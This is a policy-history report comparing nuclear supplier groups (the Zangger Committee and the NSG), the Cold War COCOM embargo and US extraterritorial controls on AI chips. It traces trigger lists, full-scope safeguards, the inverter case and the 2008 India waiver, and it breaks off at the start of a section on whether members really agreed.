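# Nuclear Supplier Groups, COCOM and US Chip Controls: Consensus Lists Compared with Extraterritorial Rules

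## How supply controls work and why suppliers undercut one another

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how to a given destination or user. Governments use such controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from states and groups they distrust. If only one government imposes a control, the buyer can try a supplier in another country. Exporting states have responded to this problem in two ways since the late 1940s. Some have formed supplier groups, which are informal bodies that agree on common lists and conditions of sale. The United States has also claimed legal power over goods and companies outside its territory, which is called extraterritorial control. Nuclear exporters formed supplier groups, US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) chips relies heavily on extraterritorial control, and the Western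 embargo of the Cold War combined both methods.

### Licences, safeguards and chips

Under a licensing system, a government publishes a list of controlled items. A company that wants to export one of them declares the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The US Export Control Act of 1949 left nearly all of this to the executive branch. According to a panel of the US National Academies, the executive could decide which products and technical data needed a licence and impose penalties, with little of the public consultation or court review that federal rules usually undergo. These principles survived three major revisions of the law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now writes and enforces the US rules on goods that are not purely military. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that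 exporters need a licence to supply with listed items.

Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, cause most of the difficulty. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, quotes a British official who said in 1979 that treating every such export as if it were for a weapons programme would badly hurt British trade, while accepting any reasonable account of the end use would allow some goods to be diverted. The ambiguity may have one advantage. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught with a suspect programme can give it up more easily if it can still claim that the purpose was always peaceful.

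For nuclear goods, the legal starting point is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members keep the right to civil nuclear energy. Article III.2 allows members to export nuclear material, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling it, to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards, which are inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards can cover only the imported reactor or fuel, or they can be full-scope and cover all nuclear material and facilities in the country, including those it built itself. The treaty requires its non-nuclear-weapon members to accept full-scope safeguards, so suppliers quarrelled over buyers outside it, such as India and Pakistan. The most sensitive exports are plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing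 spent fuel, because these are the two ways to produce the explosive material for a bomb.

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel, and developers of the largest AI models use many thousands of these chips at once. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. Chip factories depend on machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced printing machines, while Tokyo Electron of Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States dominate much of the rest. China has its own designers and manufacturers, led by Huawei and SMIC. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) point out in *Hard Then,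 Harder Now* that US strength in design software and chipmaking equipment let Washington affect exports to China from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as its own.

This report compares four arrangements. The Zangger Committee began in 1971, when nuclear exporters met to agree on what the NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" covered. Its members produced a "trigger list" of nuclear items whose export requires international safeguards in the receiving country.

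The United States convened the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) after India's nuclear explosion of 1974. The group included France, which was then outside the NPT, and agreed on wider guidelines. It decides by consensus, so each member has a veto.

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to decide what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The committee met in secret and decided unanimously. But the trade economist Bown (2023) notes that the allies then depended on American aid, and that the early lists largely followed American interests.

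Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted China's access to chip technology, at first for particular companies and from 2022 for the entire advanced chip industry. Much of what China wants to buy comes from other countries, so the United States relies on rules such as the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods because they were made with US technology, software or equipment.

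| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | Congress passes the Export Control Act; the Western allies found COCOM |
| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 1971 | The Zangger Committee begins its meetings |
| 1974 | India explodes a nuclear device |
| 1975 | The members of the future NSG start to meet |
| 1978 | The IAEA publishes the NSG guidelines, after the last full meeting of the decade |
| 1991–92 | The NSG meets again, requires full-scope safeguards and agrees a dual-use list |
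| 1994 | COCOM's members disband it |
| 1996 | Former COCOM members, Russia and others found the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser forum on arms and dual-use goods |
| 2018 | Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act |
| 2022 | US controls extend to China's advanced chip industry as a whole |

### How buyers exploit competition

Nuclear trade shows most clearly how sellers come to undercut one another. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", her word for the great powers that try to stop dangerous sales. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose from 210 different groups of four to bid against each other. The sellers may cut the price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme, or offer a larger reactor, which yields more spent fuel and so more plutonium. They also compete by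 relaxing the terms of use. Gheorghe argues that a supplier with a reputation for strict conditions loses contracts to less strict vendors. Even a company that is negotiating alone with a buyer is under this pressure, because it knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

British files examined by Stewart show that French officials said in 1975 they would harmonise their rules with those of other exporters only enough to prevent distortions from the pursuit of commercial advantage. They feared losing sales to less scrupulous competitors and did not want a nuclear COCOM.

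Gheorghe's remedy is a cartel in which the great powers press suppliers into common rules and the suppliers act together, so that buyers cannot play them off against one another. The timing fits her argument. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014, she counts seven before 1975, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after that. But the NPT and better relations between the superpowers date from the same years as the NSG, and the group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. Its published guidelines remained and may have restrained sales of whole enrichment and reprocessing plants, but a group that was not meeting is unlikely to explain all of the slowdown.

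### The supplier's choice

A simple inequality sets out what a supplier has to weigh. It is an illustration and the numbers are invented. A supplier refuses a sale when

**harm × effect of refusing + penalty > profit**

Harm is the damage the supplier expects to suffer if the buyer succeeds, for instance in building a bomb. The effect of refusing is how much the supplier's own refusal lowers the buyer's chance of success. The penalty is what the supplier expects to lose by selling, through fines, lost aid or lost access to another country's market. Profit can include jobs and diplomatic favour as well as money.

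Suppose a supplier would earn a profit of 10 from a sale and suffer a harm of 30 if the buyer succeeded. If all other suppliers refuse, its own refusal lowers the buyer's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1. Refusing is then worth 30 × 0.6 = 18, more than the profit, so the supplier refuses without any outside threat. If one rival sells, the buyer's chance is already 0.7, and a further sale would raise it only to 0.8. Refusing is then worth 30 × 0.1 = 3, so the supplier will sell unless it expects a penalty above 7, even though it fears the buyer as much as before.

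If both suppliers sell, each earns 10 but bears an added expected harm of 30 × 0.7 = 21, so both would be better off if both refused. Neither gains by refusing alone, because it would give up the 10 and reduce its expected harm by only 3.

Suppliers also differ in how much harm they expect. The table adds a supplier that expects half as much and a leading power that expects four times as much.

| Supplier and situation | Harm | Effect of refusing | Value of refusing | Penalty needed to stop a sale worth 10 |
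|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried supplier, all others refuse | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | None |
| Worried supplier, one rival sells | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | Above 7 |
| Less worried supplier, all others refuse | 15 | 0.6 | 9 | Above 1 |
| Less worried supplier, one rival sells | 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Above 8.5 |
| Leading power, one rival sells | 120 | 0.1 | 12 | None |

Agreement changes the second term, the effect of refusing. It gives each supplier reason to think that the others will refuse too, which makes its own refusal more likely to have an effect. In practice, no supplier can be certain of this. If the worried supplier puts the probability that its rival will sell at *q*, the expected effect of refusing is 0.6 − 0.5*q*, and it holds back as long as *q* is below about 53 per cent. Common lists, regular meetings and notices of refused licences all help to keep *q* low. US legislators have reasoned similarly.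 In 1977 the U.S. Congress directed that, where the President kept security controls on goods freely available abroad, he should open negotiations with the governments concerned to end that supply. The U.S. Code (2014) still described foreign availability as a "fundamental concern", to be removed through negotiation and other means.

Coercion raises the third term, the penalty. The Battle Act of 1951, as the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors recounts, threatened to cut off American aid to countries that did not cooperate in controlling trade. An extraterritorial rule does the same when a foreign company that sells risks losing US parts, tools or customers. The two instruments also reinforce each other. With an expected penalty of 4, the worried supplier keeps refusing until it thinks a rival is 80 per cent likely to sell. A penalty that stops one determined rival also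 raises the effect of everyone else's refusal from 0.1 back to 0.6, so a leading power may need to threaten only a few suppliers to keep the rest from selling.

Britain faced a choice of this kind in the late 1970s. By Stewart's account, British officials learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, devices that regulate electric current. Inverters have many ordinary industrial uses, but a few types run at the high frequencies that gas centrifuges need to enrich uranium. No shared list covered them. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade accepted a national control on inverters with evident reluctance, doubting that it would work and worrying about other trade. He thought it essential that Britain persuade other possible suppliers to follow. The government planned to approach five countries that made the devices (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands,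 France and Switzerland) and six more that might be able to. It left out other capable countries, including the Soviet Union and India. In terms of the inequality, Britain had accepted the loss of profit and was trying to make its refusal more effective by persuading other governments one by one. Coverage remained slow and uneven through the 1980s, and Stewart thinks a group that had kept meeting would probably have done better.

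### Where agreement is enough

Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, provides terms for the cases in the table. In coordination problems, states mainly need to settle on the same rule and have little reason to break it afterwards. In collaboration problems, each state gains by breaking a rule that the others keep. Martin expects multilateral bodies to suit coordination problems but handle collaboration problems poorly. The worried supplier is close to the first kind, since it wants to refuse if the others do. The less worried supplier has a collaboration problem. It prefers to sell even when everyone else refuses (10 against 9), so a shared list alone will not stop it from selling, although two such suppliers who both sell end up slightly worse off than if both had refused. Martin also describes "suasion games", in which interests are lopsided. The leading power in the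 last row is in roughly that position, because it will refuse whatever happens and its partners know it, so it can only try to persuade, pay or threaten them.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that widespread restraint under the NPT was possible only because the two superpowers colluded to coerce a few states, and that this coercion was feasible only because most states complied willingly. They support this with a formal model, diplomatic records and data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts their account of why the superpowers came together, giving more weight to strategic parity and Soviet worries about West Germany. His objection concerns the origin of the collusion more than its effect. A larger limitation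 here is that Coe and Vaynman study states that might want the bomb rather than states that might sell the parts, so their argument applies to suppliers only by analogy.

Stewart (2022), in *International Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, treats nuclear export control as a collective action problem, in which every party would gain from restraint but each has a reason to leave it to others. He argues that exporters competed because no overarching system of control existed. He traces this flaw to the 1950s, when the Atoms for Peace programme opened civil nuclear trade before any such system was in place.

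Lind and Mastanduno argue from COCOM's history that a short list of critical items tends to grow, and that growth weakens enforcement and encourages defection. The inequality may explain why. Items added later will often do less military harm and have larger civilian markets, so harm falls and profit rises until some suppliers no longer find refusal worthwhile. Lind and Mastanduno also observe that the rivalry with China affects American security more than that of US partners, while trade with China matters more to Europe and East Asia. Chorzempa (2020) argued that other countries are unlikely to share the goals of controls meant to hold back China's technological development in general or to protect an industry.

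Drezner (2000) reports that repeated statistical tests of economic sanctions found either no link between international cooperation and success or a negative one. This need not refute the case for cooperation among suppliers. Sanctions generally aim to change a target's conduct, while export controls aim to deny it a capability, and governments may seek the most partners in the cases that are hardest to win. Still, the number of governments that adopt a control does not measure what it achieves.

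### Compliance, durability and resentment

In this comparison, compliance means whether suppliers refuse sales they have agreed, or been told, not to make. Refused sales and detected breaches are both imperfect measures of it. Many refusals are never made public, and some buyers never apply because they expect to be turned down. Detected breaches can rise because suppliers cheat more or because enforcement improves. COCOM's best-known violation came to light only in 1987, when US analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had become much quieter.

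Durability here means years in force and survival through changes of government. COCOM lasted 45 years. The US chip controls have outlasted two changes of administration, although researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in 2026 that the second Trump administration had also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. The NSG's guidelines stayed in force for 13 years while the group did not meet. Martin's theory predicts that multilateral institutions should withstand shifts of power among their members better than hierarchical ones do.

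Governments show resentment of supply controls through diplomatic protests, retaliation and blocking laws, which forbid their companies to obey another state's rules. The National Academies panel found that some US measures outside the COCOM consensus, including controls on allied countries' re-exports of US products and components, had been "major irritants" in the alliance. Complaints about the NSG came mostly from developing countries outside the group, which saw suppliers combining against customers. In either case, a lack of protest is weak evidence of consent, since a government that depends on the supplier may prefer to stay silent.

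These signs allow a comparison of records, but they cannot isolate the effect of design, because the technologies and the targets also differ. Nuclear plants are few and large, and governments approve each sale, whereas AI chips are small commercial goods that pass through many hands. The nuclear lists do not name a target country, while COCOM was aimed at the Soviet bloc and the US chip controls are aimed at China. Lind and Mastanduno stress that the Soviet economy was poor at absorbing the technology it obtained, while Chinese firms are deeply involved in world trade and have built on what they acquire. Governments are also more likely to settle for consensus where their interests already agree and to use coercion where agreement has failed, which by itself would make consensus look better at winning compliance. Changes within a single arrangement provide firmer evidence, such as when a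 member's interests moved while the rules stayed the same, or when one government tried persuasion and then threats on the same supplier.

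## How nuclear suppliers agreed on shared lists

The NPT requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, but it does not define that phrase. A steel vessel built to hold a reactor core clearly qualifies, but a pump or tank that would also suit a chemical plant might not. A government that read the phrase narrowly could let its companies sell equipment without inspections, while companies in a stricter country could sell the same equipment only with inspections.

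### The Zangger Committee's trigger list

Fifteen states that supplied nuclear goods, or might soon do so, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle the matter. Some had not yet joined the treaty. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings. In a paper for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) says the group wanted a common definition and common procedures "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The members agreed that their decisions would not be legally binding, and in 1972 they reached consensus on two memoranda. Memorandum A covers nuclear material (uranium, thorium and plutonium), and Memorandum B lists equipment and other materials, such as reactors, control rods and heavy water.

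The memoranda set three conditions for exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert the material to explosives. It must accept IAEA safeguards on the material it receives and on any material it uses or produces in a supplied plant. It may re-export the goods to another such state only if that state also accepts safeguards on them. Together the two memoranda became known as the trigger list.

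Each government then announced the rules as its own policy. On 22 August 1974, eight members, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA. West Germany and the Netherlands sent a version that didn't mention any obligation under the treaty. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), which officials know by its information circular number, INFCIRC/209, reproduces the letters and memoranda.

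With this method, the members did not have to negotiate and ratify another treaty, and any of them could go further than the rest. The United States said in a separate letter that it already required safeguards on some equipment beyond the list. But each government kept discretion over how to interpret and carry out its commitment. The understandings have "no status in international law", according to a summary reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026).

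The first list was short. It exempted shipments of less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year, and reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium annually. For reprocessing plants, it listed only machines that chop up spent fuel and tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction. It covered uranium enrichment in a single line with no examples, which gave manufacturers of centrifuge parts little guidance. The committee added detail on gas centrifuges in 1984 and made its largest expansion of the enrichment section in 1994, when it listed equipment for lasers and several other methods.

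### Why Washington convened a second group

India exploded its nuclear device on 18 May 1974, three months before the members sent their letters. India had used Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, without safeguards, partly because the two countries had agreed on the sale before the IAEA existed.

The trigger list could not close this gap while a major exporter ignored it. British records examined by Stewart show that Charles Van Doren, a senior US official, blamed the committee's explicit link to the NPT, which made its approach unacceptable to France. In retrospect, he thought broader wording of the committee's conclusions might have been wiser. The United States had already brought Western suppliers together in the 1960s, after India began looking for a power reactor, but France had insisted on judging each export case by case.

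Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, discussed a new meeting of suppliers with his policy planning staff on 31 July 1974. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, keeping the group small to improve the chances of agreement. In its invitation, it proposed safeguards on all nuclear supplies and special restraint over enrichment and reprocessing technology. It also suggested stricter terms for sales that might increase the risk of regional conflict. France made clear at the outset that it would not accept an institution to formalise any agreement.

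The seven soon discussed whom to add. In November 1975 they agreed on a first round of invitations, which brought in Italy, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Poland and Switzerland followed, bringing the total to fifteen. They left out Australia because inviting it as a source of uranium would have obliged them to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. They also discussed including customers, possibly India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. The United States hesitated over Brazil, partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to learn about its talks there. The group was thus made up of sellers setting conditions for buyers who were not members, and several members worried about looking like a cartel.

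### What the 1978 guidelines required

The members had meant to keep their work secret, but press leaks and industry's need to know the rules persuaded them to publish. In January 1978 the fifteen governments sent letters to the IAEA, as the Zangger Committee's members had done. The agency published the letters the next month as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). One aim stated in most of the letters was "to remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition".

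The guidelines applied to exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belonged to the NPT. France had sought this because it regarded rules that depended on treaty membership as discriminatory. A buyer's government had to formally assure the supplier that it would not use listed items for any nuclear explosive device, which ruled out the kind of "peaceful" explosion that India claimed to have carried out. The government also had to protect the material against theft and accept IAEA safeguards on its purchases.

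Safeguards now covered technology as well as equipment. A country that bought an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, had to accept safeguards on later plants of the same type. The guidelines conclusively presumed that any such plant that started up during a period of at least 20 years used the supplied technology, so a country that had bought one centrifuge plant could not avoid inspection of the next by claiming to have designed it independently.

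The guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling the most sensitive goods and to encourage multinational ownership of plants, but did not forbid sales. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent without the supplier's agreement. Suppliers also kept a right of prior consent, so a buyer needed their approval before transferring sensitive plants, heavy water or weapons-usable material to anyone else. If a supplier believed a buyer had broken its undertakings, the members were to consult and agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear supplies. Any change to the guidelines needed unanimous consent.

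The accompanying letters show how much national practice still differed. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they lacked the laws to apply the technology rules in full. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would supply only countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities, a condition missing from the common text. Canada reserved the right to apply further principles of its own.

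### France and full-scope safeguards

The 1978 text did not require full-scope safeguards, so a country could run an imported reactor under inspection while barring inspectors from another that it had designed itself and built without the supplied technology. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to end this. By Britain's count in summer 1975, four of the seven original members favoured full-scope safeguards, and two more would accept them if France did.

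France, which had stayed outside the NPT under President de Gaulle's policy of independence, refused to make other countries accept the treaty's inspections, known as full-scope safeguards, as a condition of trade. In August 1975 British officials seeking a compromise explored a "contamination" rule, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. A letter quoted by Stewart predicted that the French would find this almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards once they saw its full implications. The writer hoped that they might then accept full-scope safeguards only for buyers of sensitive equipment and technology. In late November France agreed to guidelines that contained neither provision.

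After Jimmy Carter's election as president, the US shifted its focus to stopping the spread of reprocessing. His administration set up an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, hoping to build agreement on the issue. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation, later told Stewart that this had put off the question of full-scope safeguards. The group met on 20 and 21 September 1977 and agreed to publish its guidelines. A working group on overlapping export obligations met in 1978, but the full membership did not meet again until March 1991.

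Stewart attributes the gap mainly to France, though his own evidence suggests that the United States was also responsible for much of it. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted more meetings. French officials feared that another one would revive developing countries' suspicion that suppliers were ganging up on them. According to a British record of May 1978, however, they promised not to block a meeting that autumn if there was a general wish for one. Washington seems to have judged that it could push France no further, and it had already obtained something it wanted more, the cancellation of a French reprocessing plant for Pakistan.

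The guidelines continued to attract new adherents. Twelve of the NSG's current members joined between February 1978 and August 1990, according to the joining dates in the group's own history, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). A published text could therefore spread without meetings, but extending it to new goods was harder.

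### The inverter case

Pakistan's purchases exposed the largest omission in the NSG's trigger list. After France withdrew the reprocessing plant, Pakistan pursued a bomb through uranium enrichment and used A.Q. Khan's contacts among European suppliers to equip its centrifuge programme. The list covered complete centrifuge assemblies, but Pakistan mostly bought ordinary industrial components, including the high-frequency inverters that Britain tried to block. NSG members had discussed such "grey area" goods between 1975 and 1977 without reaching agreement.

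In the autumn of 1978, Britain's national export control and its bilateral approaches to other governments covered only inverters, not the other dual-use goods that a centrifuge plant needs. Officials met a company that Stewart's sources call Emersons and concluded that only a new export control could stop the sale. The Department of Trade official who accepted the control assumed that Britain would refuse licences only for inverters that could be used with gas centrifuges and probably would be. British diplomats also asked other governments whether they already controlled inverters intended for enrichment.

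Stewart finds that Britain did not go through the NSG because its officials worried that Pakistan might move closer to the Soviet Union and feared that Moscow would exploit an approach on the subject for political ends. France preferred informal contacts to a formal approach through the group. The United States ran a parallel diplomatic campaign against Pakistan's programme, but in line with Carter's priorities it concentrated on reprocessing while Pakistan was building centrifuges.

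The lack of meetings explains only part of the delay. Britain had signs of Pakistan's interest in inverters as early as 1976, when the NSG was still meeting regularly, but does not appear to have secured any common control then. By the time Britain approached other governments in October 1978, Pakistan had produced working centrifuges, according to Stewart. An NSG meeting would also have included the Soviet Union, which worried British officials.

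Still, agreement would have been quicker if the NSG had been active. Of the eleven governments Britain planned to approach, all except Austria had already adopted the NSG's guidelines. Britain could have proposed a technical description of the relevant inverters at a single meeting, and the others could have adopted the same list entry. When approached separately, a government that agreed could not be sure that the next would too.

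In 1981 Britain took a proposal to control centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. It argued that the committee was less open than the NSG to the charge of being a club of nuclear haves, because it had more members and drew its authority from a treaty. Britain may also have hoped to make Switzerland, the chairman's own country, face the problem. But the committee could only interpret the words "especially designed or prepared", which do not cover ordinary industrial goods, so the controls it adopted were limited. Suppliers had no shared list of dual-use nuclear goods until 1992, about 16 years after Britain first learned of Pakistan's interest.

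### The repair of 1991–92

The exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear programme prompted suppliers to act. Iraq belonged to the NPT and so had already promised to accept full-scope safeguards, but it bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make trigger-list items for itself. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use controls, denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem. He thought the Gulf War mainly provided the political support for an early agreement. The removal of some nuclear-related goods from COCOM's list gave suppliers another reason to act.

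The Netherlands hosted the March 1991 meeting in The Hague. By then France had indicated that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. A committee of the NPT's 1990 review conference had also recommended the condition, and several suppliers already applied it, including Germany and, under a 1978 law, the United States. Once France joined, all the NSG's members belonged to the treaty, so the new rule would not disturb trade among them, and agreement was much easier than it had been in 1975.

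In Warsaw in April 1992, the members agreed to make significant new nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had full-scope safeguards, with some exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. British officials noted that most members had already announced some version of this policy, but that terms varied and implementation had been "patchy". For enrichment and reprocessing plants, the members could not agree on anything stronger than their old promise of restraint.

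Dual-use goods needed different treatment because the IAEA cannot inspect every factory that owns a precision machine tool. A document in the British Foreign Office's files, summarised in *Pages 51-53 from FCO 177-96* (2023), recommended a separate list, with guidance on assessing risk, monitoring end users and consulting other suppliers. A working group met four times over nine months and reached consensus by February 1992. Britain's Ministry of Defence feared that controls on exports to nuclear-weapon states would make it harder to buy parts for British weapons.

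The members split INFCIRC/254 in two, with the trigger list and its conditions in Part 1 and the dual-use rules in Part 2. A memorandum of understanding provided for at least one meeting a year and for exchanges of information, including denial notices. When a government refuses a licence for a dual-use item, it notifies the other members, which have agreed not to approve such a transfer without first consulting it. This is known as the no-undercut commitment, although the second supplier only has to consult and may still decide to sell.

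Notices of refused licences and the duty to consult are more useful together. A notice gives the other members good evidence that at least one rival has refused, but it also reveals that a customer is still looking for a seller. The duty to consult makes it harder for another government to approve the sale quietly, because it must first explain itself to the government that gave up the sale. The arrangement cannot help when a company turns away a suspicious buyer on its own, because no government has refused a licence.

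### From a list entry to a refused sale

The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Zangger Committee are not legally binding, and members carry them out through national law. The NSG has 48 member governments, according to its slides for the NPT review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The Zangger Committee has 39, all of which also belong to the NSG.

| | Zangger trigger list | NSG Part 1 | NSG Part 2 |
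|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 1974 | 1978 | 1992 |
| Covers | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | The same, with related technology | Dual-use equipment, materials, software and technology |
| Main condition of supply to non-nuclear-weapon states | Safeguards on the supplied items, for buyers outside the NPT | Full-scope safeguards | No use in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded fuel plants |
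| Current text | INFCIRC/209/Rev.6, after a change agreed in November 2025 | INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1, April 2026 | INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2, April 2026 |

At their 2025 plenary meeting, the NSG's members changed the entry for turboexpanders on the dual-use list. A turboexpander cools a gas by letting it expand through a turbine, and very cold hydrogen is useful for making heavy water. The members lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate, and they added helium to the entry.

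The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Consultative Group can ask technical experts whether an entry has become obsolete. The experts make a recommendation, and the annual plenary decides by consensus. The process can fail because one government objects, as SIPRI reports Russia has done to new entries, or because nobody has reviewed the entry for years. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed both its lists in full between 2010 and 2013, it agreed on 54 amendments.

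Agreement in the plenary does not immediately change exporters' obligations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group put the updated dual-use list on its website in July 2025, but the IAEA did not publish it until 21 April 2026, because the group forwards its changes to the agency only every three years. Each government may act on either date, so for nine months or more, two members could apply different temperature limits to the same machine and both comply with the rules.

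National lawmaking can take longer. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, the NRC handles nuclear equipment and material, and the Energy Department handles nuclear technology and assistance. *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a single BIS rule that put into effect changes from the plenaries of June 2019 and June 2022, which means the 2019 changes took more than three years to reach US regulations.

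Suppose a manufacturer in a member state receives an order for a turboexpander. It must recognise that the machine fits the list entry and apply for a licence. If the outlet temperature is just outside the listed range, the entry does not apply. Since 2004 the guidelines have provided for "catch-all" controls, under which a government can require a licence for an unlisted item that may serve a nuclear weapons programme. These controls help only if the exporter or the government has some reason for suspicion. Each government's officials must then judge for themselves whether the buyer's stated purpose is true, because the NSG takes no collective decisions on licences. The NSG says in the IAEA circular of 2026 that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

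If the officials refuse, the other members should receive a denial notice before the buyer approaches them. In the early years notices circulated so slowly that the members decided to introduce a computerised system, and the United States now runs the group's information-sharing network. After consulting, another member may still disagree and approve the sale. Suppliers outside the group have no duty to consult. Six non-members, including India, Pakistan and Israel, have declared that they will follow the guidelines, but neither the NSG nor its members verify whether they do.

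## What the consensus rule did when members' interests diverged

The NSG's 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade because suppliers counted it as a non-nuclear-weapon state and it refused to open all its facilities to inspectors. India had tested nuclear weapons, most recently in 1998, but the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. By 2005 some of the largest suppliers wanted to sell to India anyway. But every member, including several with nothing to sell, had to agree to any change to the guidelines.

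### The India waiver of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India would separate its civilian plants from its weapons programme and accept IAEA safeguards on the civilian ones. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and the United States gave the NSG a draft waiver of the full-scope safeguards rule for India.

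The group's 45 members discussed the draft in Vienna on 21 and 22 August. Almost half of them proposed changes, about fifty in all, according to a statement by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which opposed the deal. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objectors. They wanted trade to stop if India conducted another nuclear test, and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. India demanded a "clean" exemption without such terms.

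Two days before the second meeting opened on 4 September, Howard Berman, chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, published answers that the Bush administration had asked his committee to keep private. In them the administration told Congress that its promises of fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Varadarajan (2008), in *Thirty words that saved the day*, a report from Vienna for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, describes New Zealand and Ireland asking why the NSG should accept weaker terms than those described to Congress.

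Germany, which held the chair, had been urging India for weeks to put its policies in writing. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a written statement that reaffirmed the country's voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing and its willingness to negotiate an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. All six objectors welcomed the statement but still wanted to tie the waiver to it. Norway, the Netherlands and others suggested citing it in the paragraph that authorised trade.

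Accounts differ on which members held out on the last night. Varadarajan reports that New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China were still undecided at 2 a.m. on 6 September but had all agreed by the time the meeting resumed at 11. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, names only Austria and Ireland as holdouts, with China reportedly encouraging them. Both describe high-level American intervention. Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, lobbied foreign officials by telephone, and Bush reportedly called President Hu Jintao of China. The Chinese delegation did not attend the final session. After three more hours, the German chair announced a consensus.

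The members adopted the new policy "based on the commitments and actions" that India had reiterated the day before, and "without prejudice to national positions". The objectors had wanted the first phrase, and Argentina and Brazil obtained the second to protect their own policy on enrichment and reprocessing. Members could now send trigger-list and dual-use goods to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, and they undertook to tell one another about certain transfers they approved. They also repeated their existing promise of restraint on enrichment and reprocessing. The summary in Nonproarchive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) also describes the chair's duty to consult India, a non-member, about changes to the guidelines.

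The waiver did not automatically end trade after a test. If any member believed that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the others had to meet, but members could end trade as a group only by consensus. India opposed automatic termination, and so did Russia and France, which did not want a committee to force such a decision on them.

Several governments then issued their own interpretations. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. Ireland also said it understood that no member intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Indian officials read the exemption as creating no new commitment.

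### Whether the members really agreed

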